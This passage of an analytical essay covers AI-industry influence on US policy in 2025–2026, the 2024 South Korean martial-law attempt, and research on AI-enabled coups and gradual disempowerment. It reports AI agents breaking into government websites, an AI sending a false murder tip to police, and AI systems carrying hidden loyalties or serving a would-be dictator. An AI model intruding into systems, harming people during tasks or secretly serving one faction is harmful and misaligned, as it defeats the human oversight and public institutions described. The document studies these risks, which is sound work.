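Anthropic's trustees and founders decide only what Anthropic does. A government can ban a company's product, sue the company or write the rules for its industry, so AI companies have good reason to seek influence over governments. A government that wants powerful AI also has reason to seek influence over the companies. In the United States, both pressures grew quickly in 2025 and 2026.

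### How to prove that an industry has captured its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which uses it to get subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Many people had thought that governments imposed it to protect the public. In Stigler's account, politicians supply regulation in return for votes and money. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, because heavy lorries took their freight, while farmers wanted high ones. States with more farm lorries tended to have higher limits.

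An industry often wins such contests because it has few members and each has a lot at stake. Suppose a safety law would cost six AI companies $1 billion a year in total and spare each of 340 million Americans $5 worth of harm. The law would be worth having, since its benefits of $1.7 billion exceed its cost. But hardly anyone will spend a day lobbying for $5, while each company could spend tens of millions of dollars to defeat the law and still save money.

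Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege, since nearly every policy benefits someone in the industry. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A researcher has to define the public interest in a way that others could dispute with evidence, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and that its actions could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter also described corrosive capture, a type Stigler had mostly overlooked, in which an industry uses its influence to weaken rules instead of using rules to keep out competitors.

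### Money and access

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to just over $3 million over the same period. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million in 2025.

Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started in August 2025, said it raised $125 million that year. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates of both parties who want a single, light set of national rules for AI, and argues that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Even if such a campaign fails, it shows other legislators that sponsoring a safety bill may bring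 them well-funded opposition.

Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Donald Trump. Brockman described their donations as support for American innovation and constructive dialogue between the government and the technology industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. AI companies and their investors therefore funded both sides of the argument, but on these figures the side opposed to state laws had about six times as much money.

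An industry can influence officials without donating money. One of Trump's advisers on AI, David Sacks, is a venture capitalist. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they share its social circles or admire its people. Cultural capture is hard to prove because the officials can be sincere and the industry may not have intended to influence them.

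### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a state has to pay lawyers to defend its law, and a legislature short of money may decide not to pass another.

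States kept legislating anyway. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, and New York passed one that takes effect a year later. Duball described Congress as still at an impasse in September 2026, with Trump opposed to federal legislation, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Most of the newer state bills dealt with chatbots and automated decisions, so few states were trying to regulate the risks of the most powerful systems.

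### The accord of 29 September 2026

In the weeks before the accord, AI companies disclosed a series of security failures. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Another agent had broken into the website of Australia's public health system. Several company leaders called for slower development. Trump threatened to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against companies that tried to slow down, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026).

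On 29 September Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House. He and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The companies agreed to four steps. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment through "robust internal controls", give a team the authority to keep models from breaking into other systems, work with an "independent external auditor", and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that some companies were already doing some of this. The accord left open the possibility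 of turning the steps into law "over time".

The agreement contains no penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it, but didn't name any. In a critical commentary, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) pointed out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. California's law has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

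| | White House accord | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | An external auditor who works with the company | Not compulsory |
| Who receives reports | A committee of the company's own board | A state office, usually within 15 days of a critical safety incident |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A company bound by both would have an auditor that could find a hidden problem and a state office that could punish the company for failing to report an incident. But the auditor would have no duty to tell the office what it found. In terms of Tirole's model of bribery, the company gains from the auditor's silence, and the accord gives the auditor no reward for reporting to the public.

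Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes the accord's description of "four layers of controls and auditing". The layers are less independent than the description suggests, because the company employs the engineers and the security team, pays the auditor and chooses most of what the board committee reads. A delay that threatened the company's finances would put pressure on all four layers at once.

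Australia's experience shows why it matters who receives the reports. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the break-in there in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents that omitted the case, and it has since apologised. The accord would have sent an audit report on such a break-in to OpenAI's board, not to Australia.

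### What the three-part test shows

One reasonable definition of the public interest is that someone who doesn't profit from a powerful AI system should check it before the company releases it. Many Americans seem to agree. Austin cites a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, and another in which 57% wanted federal regulation immediately. Trump sees the public interest differently. He thinks AI will bring enormous growth and that the United States must not come second to China. Carpenter and Moss require only that evidence could count against a definition, not that everyone agree on it, so this part of the test is met.

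Federal policy moved away from independent checks. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The accord restored some of the testing but not the duty to tell the government about it.

Whether policy moved towards the industry's interest depends on the company. The accord suited investors and companies that wanted to keep moving fast better than it suited those asking for binding rules. The day before the lunch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had given the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. He signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility". All the signatories did get federal approval to meet regularly and set standards together, a benefit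 Stigler would have recognised. Without that approval, such meetings could have raised antitrust problems, and large companies can write standards that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

The evidence on the industry's role is the most incomplete. Leading the Future's opposition to strict state laws is open and well funded, so there is little doubt about intent. But the Republican Party promised in July 2024 to revoke Biden's order, more than a year before the fund existed. The later donations can't have influenced that promise, though earlier lobbying may have. Competition with China also gave Trump his own reason to oppose regulation. Messages or drafts showing that officials had changed their position at a donor's request would be much stronger evidence of capture.

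Part of the industry tried to weaken government control of AI, and federal control did get weaker, but the public evidence doesn't show that the industry's efforts caused this.

### The defence department and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the defence department does not easily fit a simple account of industry capture. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract banned the use of Anthropic's Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

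Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the later court opinion and shows how quickly the dispute moved.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth orders that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
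| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Anthropic said it supported national security work but would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department replied that it had no interest in either. It argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to add its own limits. It also feared losing a tool during an operation. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work and said the agreement contained similar limits.

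Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Even if the department had paid the whole $200 million in a single year, it would have been less than 1% of the company's revenue. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally stop buying. The supply-chain label went further because it also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, ruling that the department had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic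 a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department thought its contract allowed. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

The two rulings can both be right, because a government may be entitled to reject a supplier it can't rely on but not to punish that supplier for speaking out. But the practical result favoured the government. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled, and the department said that month that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A victory for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the removal.

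The government says an elected administration was refusing to let a private company set military policy, and no one would want every arms manufacturer to decide how its weapons are used. Anthropic says the government used a law against sabotage to break a safeguard it found inconvenient. Neither account shows whether anyone involved put power ahead of purpose. Either way, the contract's limits didn't restrain the department, since it could turn to other suppliers. If four companies each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a request, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen. A limit on military use that applied to every supplier would have to come from Congress.

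### The case for letting the industry regulate itself

The Anthropic dispute also strengthens one argument for self-regulation. A federal agency that licensed AI models would give the president control over every company's products, and a president who disliked a company's politics could delay its licences. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls.

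The companies have most of the people who understand the newest AI systems, and Trump said it was hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The companies can also change a test in a week, while a government rule may take years. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor who spoke to Rugaber and colleagues, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that companies need to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours small government.

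There is also some evidence that companies will restrain themselves, though it is mixed. The day before the accord, OpenAI stopped the release of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from staff months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders learned of the executives' decision only because someone gave emails to the newspaper.

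Self-regulation has worked better in other industries when a public body stood behind it. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and can reject its rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a similar organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to start by early 2027. It would coordinate testing before release and set rules for reporting incidents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had said in July that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like FINRA, and warned that its success would depend on the details of its design.

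The plan so far has no counterpart to the SEC. Austin objects that the companies would pay for the new authority and nobody would supervise it. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, sees a wider trend of AI providers setting the standards for judging their own systems. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Congress could provide this without creating the presidential regulator that Gadinis objects to. For example, it could give courts the power to enforce the standards, so that neither the companies nor the White House would make the final decision.

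### Who pushed back

State legislatures have been the most effective counterweight so far. The Senate's 99–1 vote protected their right to pass AI laws, and the laws in California and New York carry fines. But these two states supply most of the binding law on advanced models, which makes them an obvious target for anyone who wants to weaken the rules. Congress could remove both states' rules at once by overriding state laws without replacing them.

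Courts ruled both for and against the government in the Anthropic dispute, so judges were at least not simply following the administration. Private lawsuits also matter more when there are few regulations. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer fraud law. If courts hold companies liable for what their agents do, insurers and investors will have their own reasons to ask about safety.

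The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, is harder to classify. It opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and safeguards. In late October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC could give the accord legal force, because it has long treated a company's broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as illegal deception. A company that signed the accord but never hired an auditor might therefore face an FTC case.

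But the commission's independence is in doubt. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the accord and announced the investigation the next morning. Days later Trump appointed him to a new Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relations with the companies Ferguson is investigating. An FTC official told reporters that the United States had to win the AI race "absolutely". Austin suggests that the administration could use the threat of enforcement to control which kinds of cooperation the companies attempt, including any agreement to slow down. If Austin is right, the investigation could make companies less willing to be cautious.

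The administration also began to demand more than the accord contains. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The Super Intelligence Force then declared that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called this a striking claim of federal authority so soon after Trump approved a voluntary system. A reporting duty would fill one of the accord's largest gaps, but without a law behind it, officials could enforce it against one company and not another.

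Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Americans were voting on many other issues, so the result isn't a verdict on AI policy, though local opposition to data centres had been growing in both parties. The new Congress can hold hearings and demand documents from January 2027. Passing laws will be harder, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

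### How long repair can wait

In his August paper *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines whether governments that decided to restrain AI in the future would still be able to. He gives reasons to think that if federal policy has drifted from the public interest, a few lost years might matter even though a later Congress or president can change the policy. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI.

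Barnett starts from a plan in which governments ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. To enforce the ban, they gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the limit useless. The plan works as long as dangerous models need huge clusters to train. Better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability each year, by estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 3,700 after three years at the slow rate, or 28 after two years at the fast rate. A government would have great trouble finding 28 chips.

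Training a dangerous model would remove most of the options for controlling it. A model that needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and people can copy it like any other file. Even a government that deleted all its copies could not prove to a rival that none were left.

The paper lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Company influence is among the reversible ones, which is more hopeful than Stigler's theory might suggest. But Barnett thinks that company influence and society's dependence on AI reinforce each other. That dependence is difficult to reverse, and it worsens the effects of developing a catastrophically dangerous model, which is almost impossible to reverse.

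In the earlier model of capture and repair, a recovered institution could resume its work. In Barnett's account, a government might escape the industry's influence in 2029 but no longer have any practical way to use its freedom. He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so he recommends acting early. His argument depends on the plan's assumption that limiting computing power is the best way to control AI. Governments that rely on lawsuits or published safety reports would lose less as chips spread, but they would also have less power to stop a dangerous model before someone trained it.

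Tracking chips now would cost the industry fairly little and wouldn't commit any government to a ban. It would also let people who disagree about how dangerous AI is put off deciding on a ban while keeping the option open. The September accord covers only how companies manage their own models, so the number of untracked chips can keep growing even if every signatory complies.

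## South Korea, December 2024: a seizure of power stopped in one night

South Korea's attempted takeover was public from the first minute, whereas people can dispute for years whether an industry has captured its regulator. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared on live television that he was imposing martial law, which gives the army control of public order. The National Assembly voted to cancel it 2 hours and 35 minutes later, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

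### Before the declaration

Yoon, a conservative former prosecutor, won the presidency in 2022 but never had a majority in the assembly. The opposition Democratic Party kept its majority in the April 2024 election. By December the assembly had proposed 22 motions to impeach officials during his term, and one of its committees had cut his budget. Yoon had vetoed three bills to set up an investigation of his wife.

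In March 2024 Yoon reportedly told senior officials over dinner that he would soon declare martial law. The defence minister and the head of the intelligence service objected. That September Yoon moved the defence minister to another job and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, the head of the presidential guard, who had attended Yoon's high school. Former pupils of the school also led the interior ministry and military counterintelligence. When lawmakers asked Kim at his confirmation hearing whether he would recommend martial law, he called the idea out of date and asked whether the military would even obey.

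### The night by the clock

South Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. Yoon's cabinet meeting lasted five minutes. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon called 11 members to his office, and that several later testified he had simply informed them of his decision. He called nine others too late or not at all.

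At 22:28, a minute after the declaration, Kim Yong-hyun told the head of military counterintelligence to arrest several politicians. By 23:04 police had blocked every entrance to the assembly. At 23:25 the army's chief of staff, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the assembly's, and put the media under military control.

Special forces asked at 22:48 to fly helicopters to the assembly. The command that controls Seoul's restricted airspace refused several times because nobody would explain what the flights were for, and gave permission only at 23:31. During those 43 minutes, lawmakers climbed the assembly's walls with help from citizens. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, broadcast his climb over a fence and urged people to come.

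The helicopters approached at about 23:50. Staff and lawmakers' aides piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Some soldiers broke windows and got into the building but never reached the main chamber, where the session opened at 00:48.

Around that time, Yoon called the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun. According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the Constitutional Court's later verdict, Yoon told him to break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there". Kwak testified that he considered the order clearly illegal and told his troops to stay out of the chamber.

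At 01:02 the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to cancel martial law. They needed 151 votes, a majority of the assembly's 300 seats. Troops began to leave nine minutes after the vote. Yoon waited until 04:26 to announce that he would lift the decree, and his cabinet approved this at 04:30.

### Removal from office and the trials

Removing Yoon was harder than cancelling his decree, because impeachment takes 200 votes. Most of his party, the People Power Party, boycotted the first attempt on 7 December, and it failed. A week later 204 lawmakers voted to impeach him, which suspended him from office. On 3 January 2025 about 200 presidential guards and soldiers stopped investigators from arresting him. The investigators arrested him on 15 January.

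The Constitutional Court then had to confirm the removal. It heard 16 witnesses, and on 4 April all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. Hong (2025) points out in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the ninth seat was empty and that two more judges were due to retire on 18 April, which would have left the court without a quorum. Lee won the presidential election that followed in June.

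| Criminal case against Yoon | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life imprisonment in February 2026; appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation, using guards to resist arrest | Seven years, final since July 2026 |
| Sending drones over North Korea's capital | 30 years, cut to 23 on appeal on 4 December 2026 |
| Perjury about the cabinet meeting | Acquittal, final since 26 November 2026 |

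In the drone case, prosecutors accused Yoon of trying to provoke North Korea in October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). In the insurrection case, which is the most serious, prosecutors are again asking for the death penalty. The only other sentence the law allows for a ringleader is life imprisonment, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026).

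Yoon says he never meant to seize power. 홍 and 이 (2026), in *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고(종합)*, report his closing statement to the appeal court in November. He said he had wanted to alert the public to a paralysed government and had always expected the assembly to cancel the decree. He denied ordering a blockade or any arrests, and said that a few hours of martial law with no deaths could not be an insurrection. His lawyers pointed out that courts had acquitted officers who went to the assembly and the election commission that night.

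The trial court agreed with part of this. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges refused to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself, because that might deter a future president from using the army in a real emergency. They convicted Yoon because he sent troops to stop the assembly from working. If he had wanted lawmakers to cancel the decree, he would have had no reason to order soldiers to drag them out before they could vote. The officers' acquittals don't settle the matter either, because a subordinate may not know the purpose of an order. At Yoon's trial, the judges acquitted two defendants for lack of evidence that they shared his purpose.

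### Who complied and who refused

| Level | Response | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Failed | Most members reportedly objected, but the declaration went ahead |
| Defence minister and army chief | Complied | One organised the operation and the other issued the decree |
| Special forces commander | Complied, then refused | Sent troops, but withheld live ammunition and kept them out of the chamber |
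| Police chiefs | Mostly complied | Sealed off the assembly; the national chief says he ignored a request to track politicians |
| Intelligence service | Refused | The deputy director would not help with arrests, and Yoon fired him |
| Officers and soldiers | Hesitated | Many carried out orders slowly; some on their way to the election commission pulled over at rest stops |
| Assembly | Acted | 172 opposition lawmakers and 18 from Yoon's party voted |
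| Public | Resisted | Helped lawmakers get in and confronted soldiers |
| Courts | Held, but later | Removed Yoon after four months and convicted him after fourteen |

The cabinet, the defence ministry and the police failed partly because the president chose their leaders. He also had time to replace a defence minister who disagreed with him. The assembly's own security was compromised too. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* lists the head of its guard, sentenced to three years, among those convicted with Yoon. Kim Yong-hyun got 30 years and the national police chief 12.

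Some of the evidence for refusal comes from people who had good reason to exaggerate it after the attempt failed. But the Constitutional Court also found that the assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Hundreds of troops were in the building and none forced their way into the chamber, which fits the court's finding.

Yoon's plan depended on many people obeying quickly and in the right order, while the assembly needed only 151 members in one room. The attempt could therefore fail even after several levels had yielded, whereas in the earlier model capturing any one level is enough. Resistance at one level also helped resistance at others. The crowd slowed the soldiers, which gave lawmakers time to vote, and the vote gave reluctant officers a lawful reason to leave.

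### Design and luck

The assembly's power to cancel martial law is the clearest example of good design. The constitution requires the president to comply with a majority vote, and the assembly doesn't need the consent of the cabinet, the army or a court. The duty to consult the cabinet was a much weaker protection because it relied on people the president had appointed. *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes Yoon's defeat to the assembly and then the judiciary fulfilling their roles.

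But the assembly's power works best when the president's opponents control it. The opposition had enough votes that night without Yoon's party, whose floor leader had called its members to party headquarters instead. Only 18 of the party's 108 lawmakers voted to cancel the decree. If the two sides' seat counts had been reversed, the opposition would have needed at least 43 votes from the president's party. A president with a majority would have had less reason to declare martial law but a better chance of keeping it in force.

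Since June 2025 the Democratic Party has held both the presidency and the largest share of seats in the assembly. It is pursuing a parliamentary inquiry into the chief justice, and some of its members want to impeach him. It also wants a special prosecutor to examine whether earlier prosecutors fabricated cases, including some against President Lee. Yoon told the appeal court that politicians were destroying the justice system. The party may have legitimate complaints about those cases, but judges would be a weaker safeguard if they feared punishment for their rulings.

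Memory of military rule also helped, although no one designed it as a safeguard. During South Korea's previous martial law, in 1980, General Chun Doo-hwan's troops killed protesters in the city of Gwangju, so older Koreans knew what a military takeover could mean. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* quotes Daniel Sneider, who reported from South Korea in the 1980s, on the passion of young people facing this danger for the first time. Their response suggests that people can resist a dictatorship without having lived through one, though a country without that history might have reacted more slowly.

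The plotters also made mistakes. The trial court cited the plan's lack of sophistication as one reason for not imposing the death penalty. Many soldiers learned their destination only on the way, and Yoon ordered the chamber cleared when lawmakers were already starting their session. Secrecy made coordination worse. Nobody would tell the officers who controlled the airspace the purpose of a flight, so they could not approve it.

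Without that 43-minute delay, the helicopters might have arrived at about 23:07, just after the police closed the gates. Keeping out 40 of the 190 lawmakers would have left the assembly one vote short. Yoon also chose an evening during the assembly's regular session, when many members were probably in or near Seoul and much of the public was still awake. A declaration at three in the morning during a recess would have given troops much more time.

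The constitution did little to stop the conflict between president and legislature from escalating. According to Just Security, the trial court observed that advanced democracies usually have better ways to ease such a deadlock before anyone considers using soldiers. The Constitutional Court found that both sides had failed to compromise, but that Yoon still had lawful options, such as vetoing bills and contesting impeachments in court.

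### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents the standard list of coups. It defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses an updated version of the list, counts 491 coups since 1950, about half of them successful.

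The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. Even the lower figure is a poor guide to the chances of a randomly chosen plot, because people who expect to fail rarely start one.

Neither rate applies directly to Yoon, because he was already president. Political scientists call what he did a self-coup or autocoup, a leader's attempt to gain or keep power by unlawful means. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* treats autocoups as a separate category. A leader who attempts one has advantages over an ordinary plotter, since he commands the army and can appoint its generals, but he depends on laws that his subordinates can cite against him.

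If about half of ordinary coups fail, one failure is weak evidence that a country's safeguards are unusually good. The South Korean case is stronger evidence of how an attempt fails, because courts have established what many of the people involved did and when.

### Rival armed forces as protection

Many rulers protect themselves from their own army by creating armed forces outside its command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, a practice researchers call counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin tested it with data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, and less because it makes coordination between the forces harder.

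But it did not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), a summary of De Bruin's later book, attributes the increase to resentment within the regular army.

The larger drawback is the risk of war. De Bruin (2016) reports in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* that about a quarter of civil wars begin when security forces split after a failed coup. According to the Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to where the army has an armed rival. Powell (2014) also found, in *Trading coups for civil war*, that efforts to prevent coups generally increase the risk of civil war. This may be because an army weakened to protect its ruler is less able to defeat rebels.

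A country can't rely on a rival force to protect it from its own president, because he usually controls that force too. South Korea's presidential guard did nothing to stop martial law, and a month later it blocked the president's arrest. Its former chief had helped to plan the takeover as defence minister.

On 3 December, by contrast, Kwak refused without ordering his troops to fight another unit, and the soldiers on the road to the election commission deliberately travelled slowly. This kind of refusal carries little risk of civil war and doesn't require a second army. But a president can weaken it by promoting officers who obey, or by replacing soldiers with machines that carry out orders immediately.

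## If AI systems replace the people who can refuse

A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow his orders, officials to carry out his decrees, and most citizens to go along. Any of them can refuse, as South Korea's special forces commander did when he kept his troops out of the assembly chamber. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could do these people's work and so remove the need for their consent.

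Replacing people with AI systems would also make plots easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people in key posts, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems that never expose the plot fill all but 50 of the posts, the chance rises to 61%.

Nobody has yet seized a country this way. The argument concerns AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials as well as programmers.

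### Three ways to control the AI

The simplest case is AI that is openly loyal to one person. Soldiers and civil servants owe duties to the law as well as to their superiors, but a government could commission AI systems that obey only the head of state. He could defend this as ordinary military discipline. Each decision to replace people with machines could also have its own good reason, such as saving money or soldiers' lives.

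An AI system with a hidden loyalty would seem to serve its users while secretly advancing the interests of one person or group. Hidden loyalty is harder to build than open loyalty, but the plotter doesn't need any authority over the institution that uses the system. A developer's leaders or a spy with access to the training process could build it in. Because AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors, a system with a hidden loyalty might pass it on. An army that bought such systems could find in a crisis that its weapons followed someone else's orders.

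Exclusive access doesn't require a disloyal system. If one developer gets far ahead, a few of its leaders could set many copies of its strongest model to work on political strategy, hacking or weapons design before anyone else had a comparable one. The refusals ordinary users meet would not stop them, because developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack safeguards. These versions have legitimate uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, describes how the company used a helpful-only version of the previous model to probe the new one for bad behaviour.

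80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short summary based on the report, describes three paths from there to a coup. In a military coup, someone gains control of AI weapons that follow even unethical orders. In the second path, political leaders, elected or not, use AI surveillance and law enforcement to subdue their opponents. In the third, an AI developer takes over, either through hidden loyalties in the systems it sells or by gaining enough wealth and resources to overpower other institutions. A president who already commands an army could rely on open loyalty, but the head of a company has no army and would need one of the other two.

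### Safeguards for developers and governments

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to adopt rules against helping with coups and to apply them to their own executives as well as to customers. They also want developers to inspect their models for hidden loyalties, protect them from tampering, monitor how staff use them and restrict access to helpful-only versions. To prevent exclusive access, developers would share strong capabilities with several outside institutions and publish how they want their models to behave.

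Governments would make these measures compulsory and build enough technical skill in both the legislature and the executive to check them. They would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. 80,000 Hours adds that extreme actions by military AI should require several independent authorisations.

Many of these safeguards depend on the people they would restrain. A chief executive who wanted an AI system to have a hidden loyalty could appoint the security team that checks for one, and a president could choose the officials who authorise extreme actions. These safeguards are therefore easier to adopt early, while nobody knows who will be in a position to abuse the technology and rivals have reason to fear each other.

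### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that states and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Besides the visible controls of voting and consumer choice, people have influence because a government can't function without taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company can't function without workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

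Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers invested in schools and extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think such investment helped turn autocracies like South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. States that live on oil revenue tend to invest less in their people and grant them fewer rights, because they can pay for an army and buy the loyalty of important people without taxing the rest.

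If AI produced most of a country's wealth, the government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, as an oil state funds itself from oil. With AI police and soldiers, the government would no longer fear its own security forces or risk their refusing an order. AI systems might also draft laws too complex for people to understand. Elections could continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring voters.

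When one part of society corrects a problem in another, people can become more dependent on the part that made the correction. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state can tax AI and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves the economic problem but makes everyone more vulnerable if the state goes wrong.

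Replacing people who can refuse with AI systems differs from earlier cases of capture because there may be no captor. Every minister and manager could be choosing the cheaper and better service, and every AI system could be doing what its owner wants.

### Where the remedies conflict

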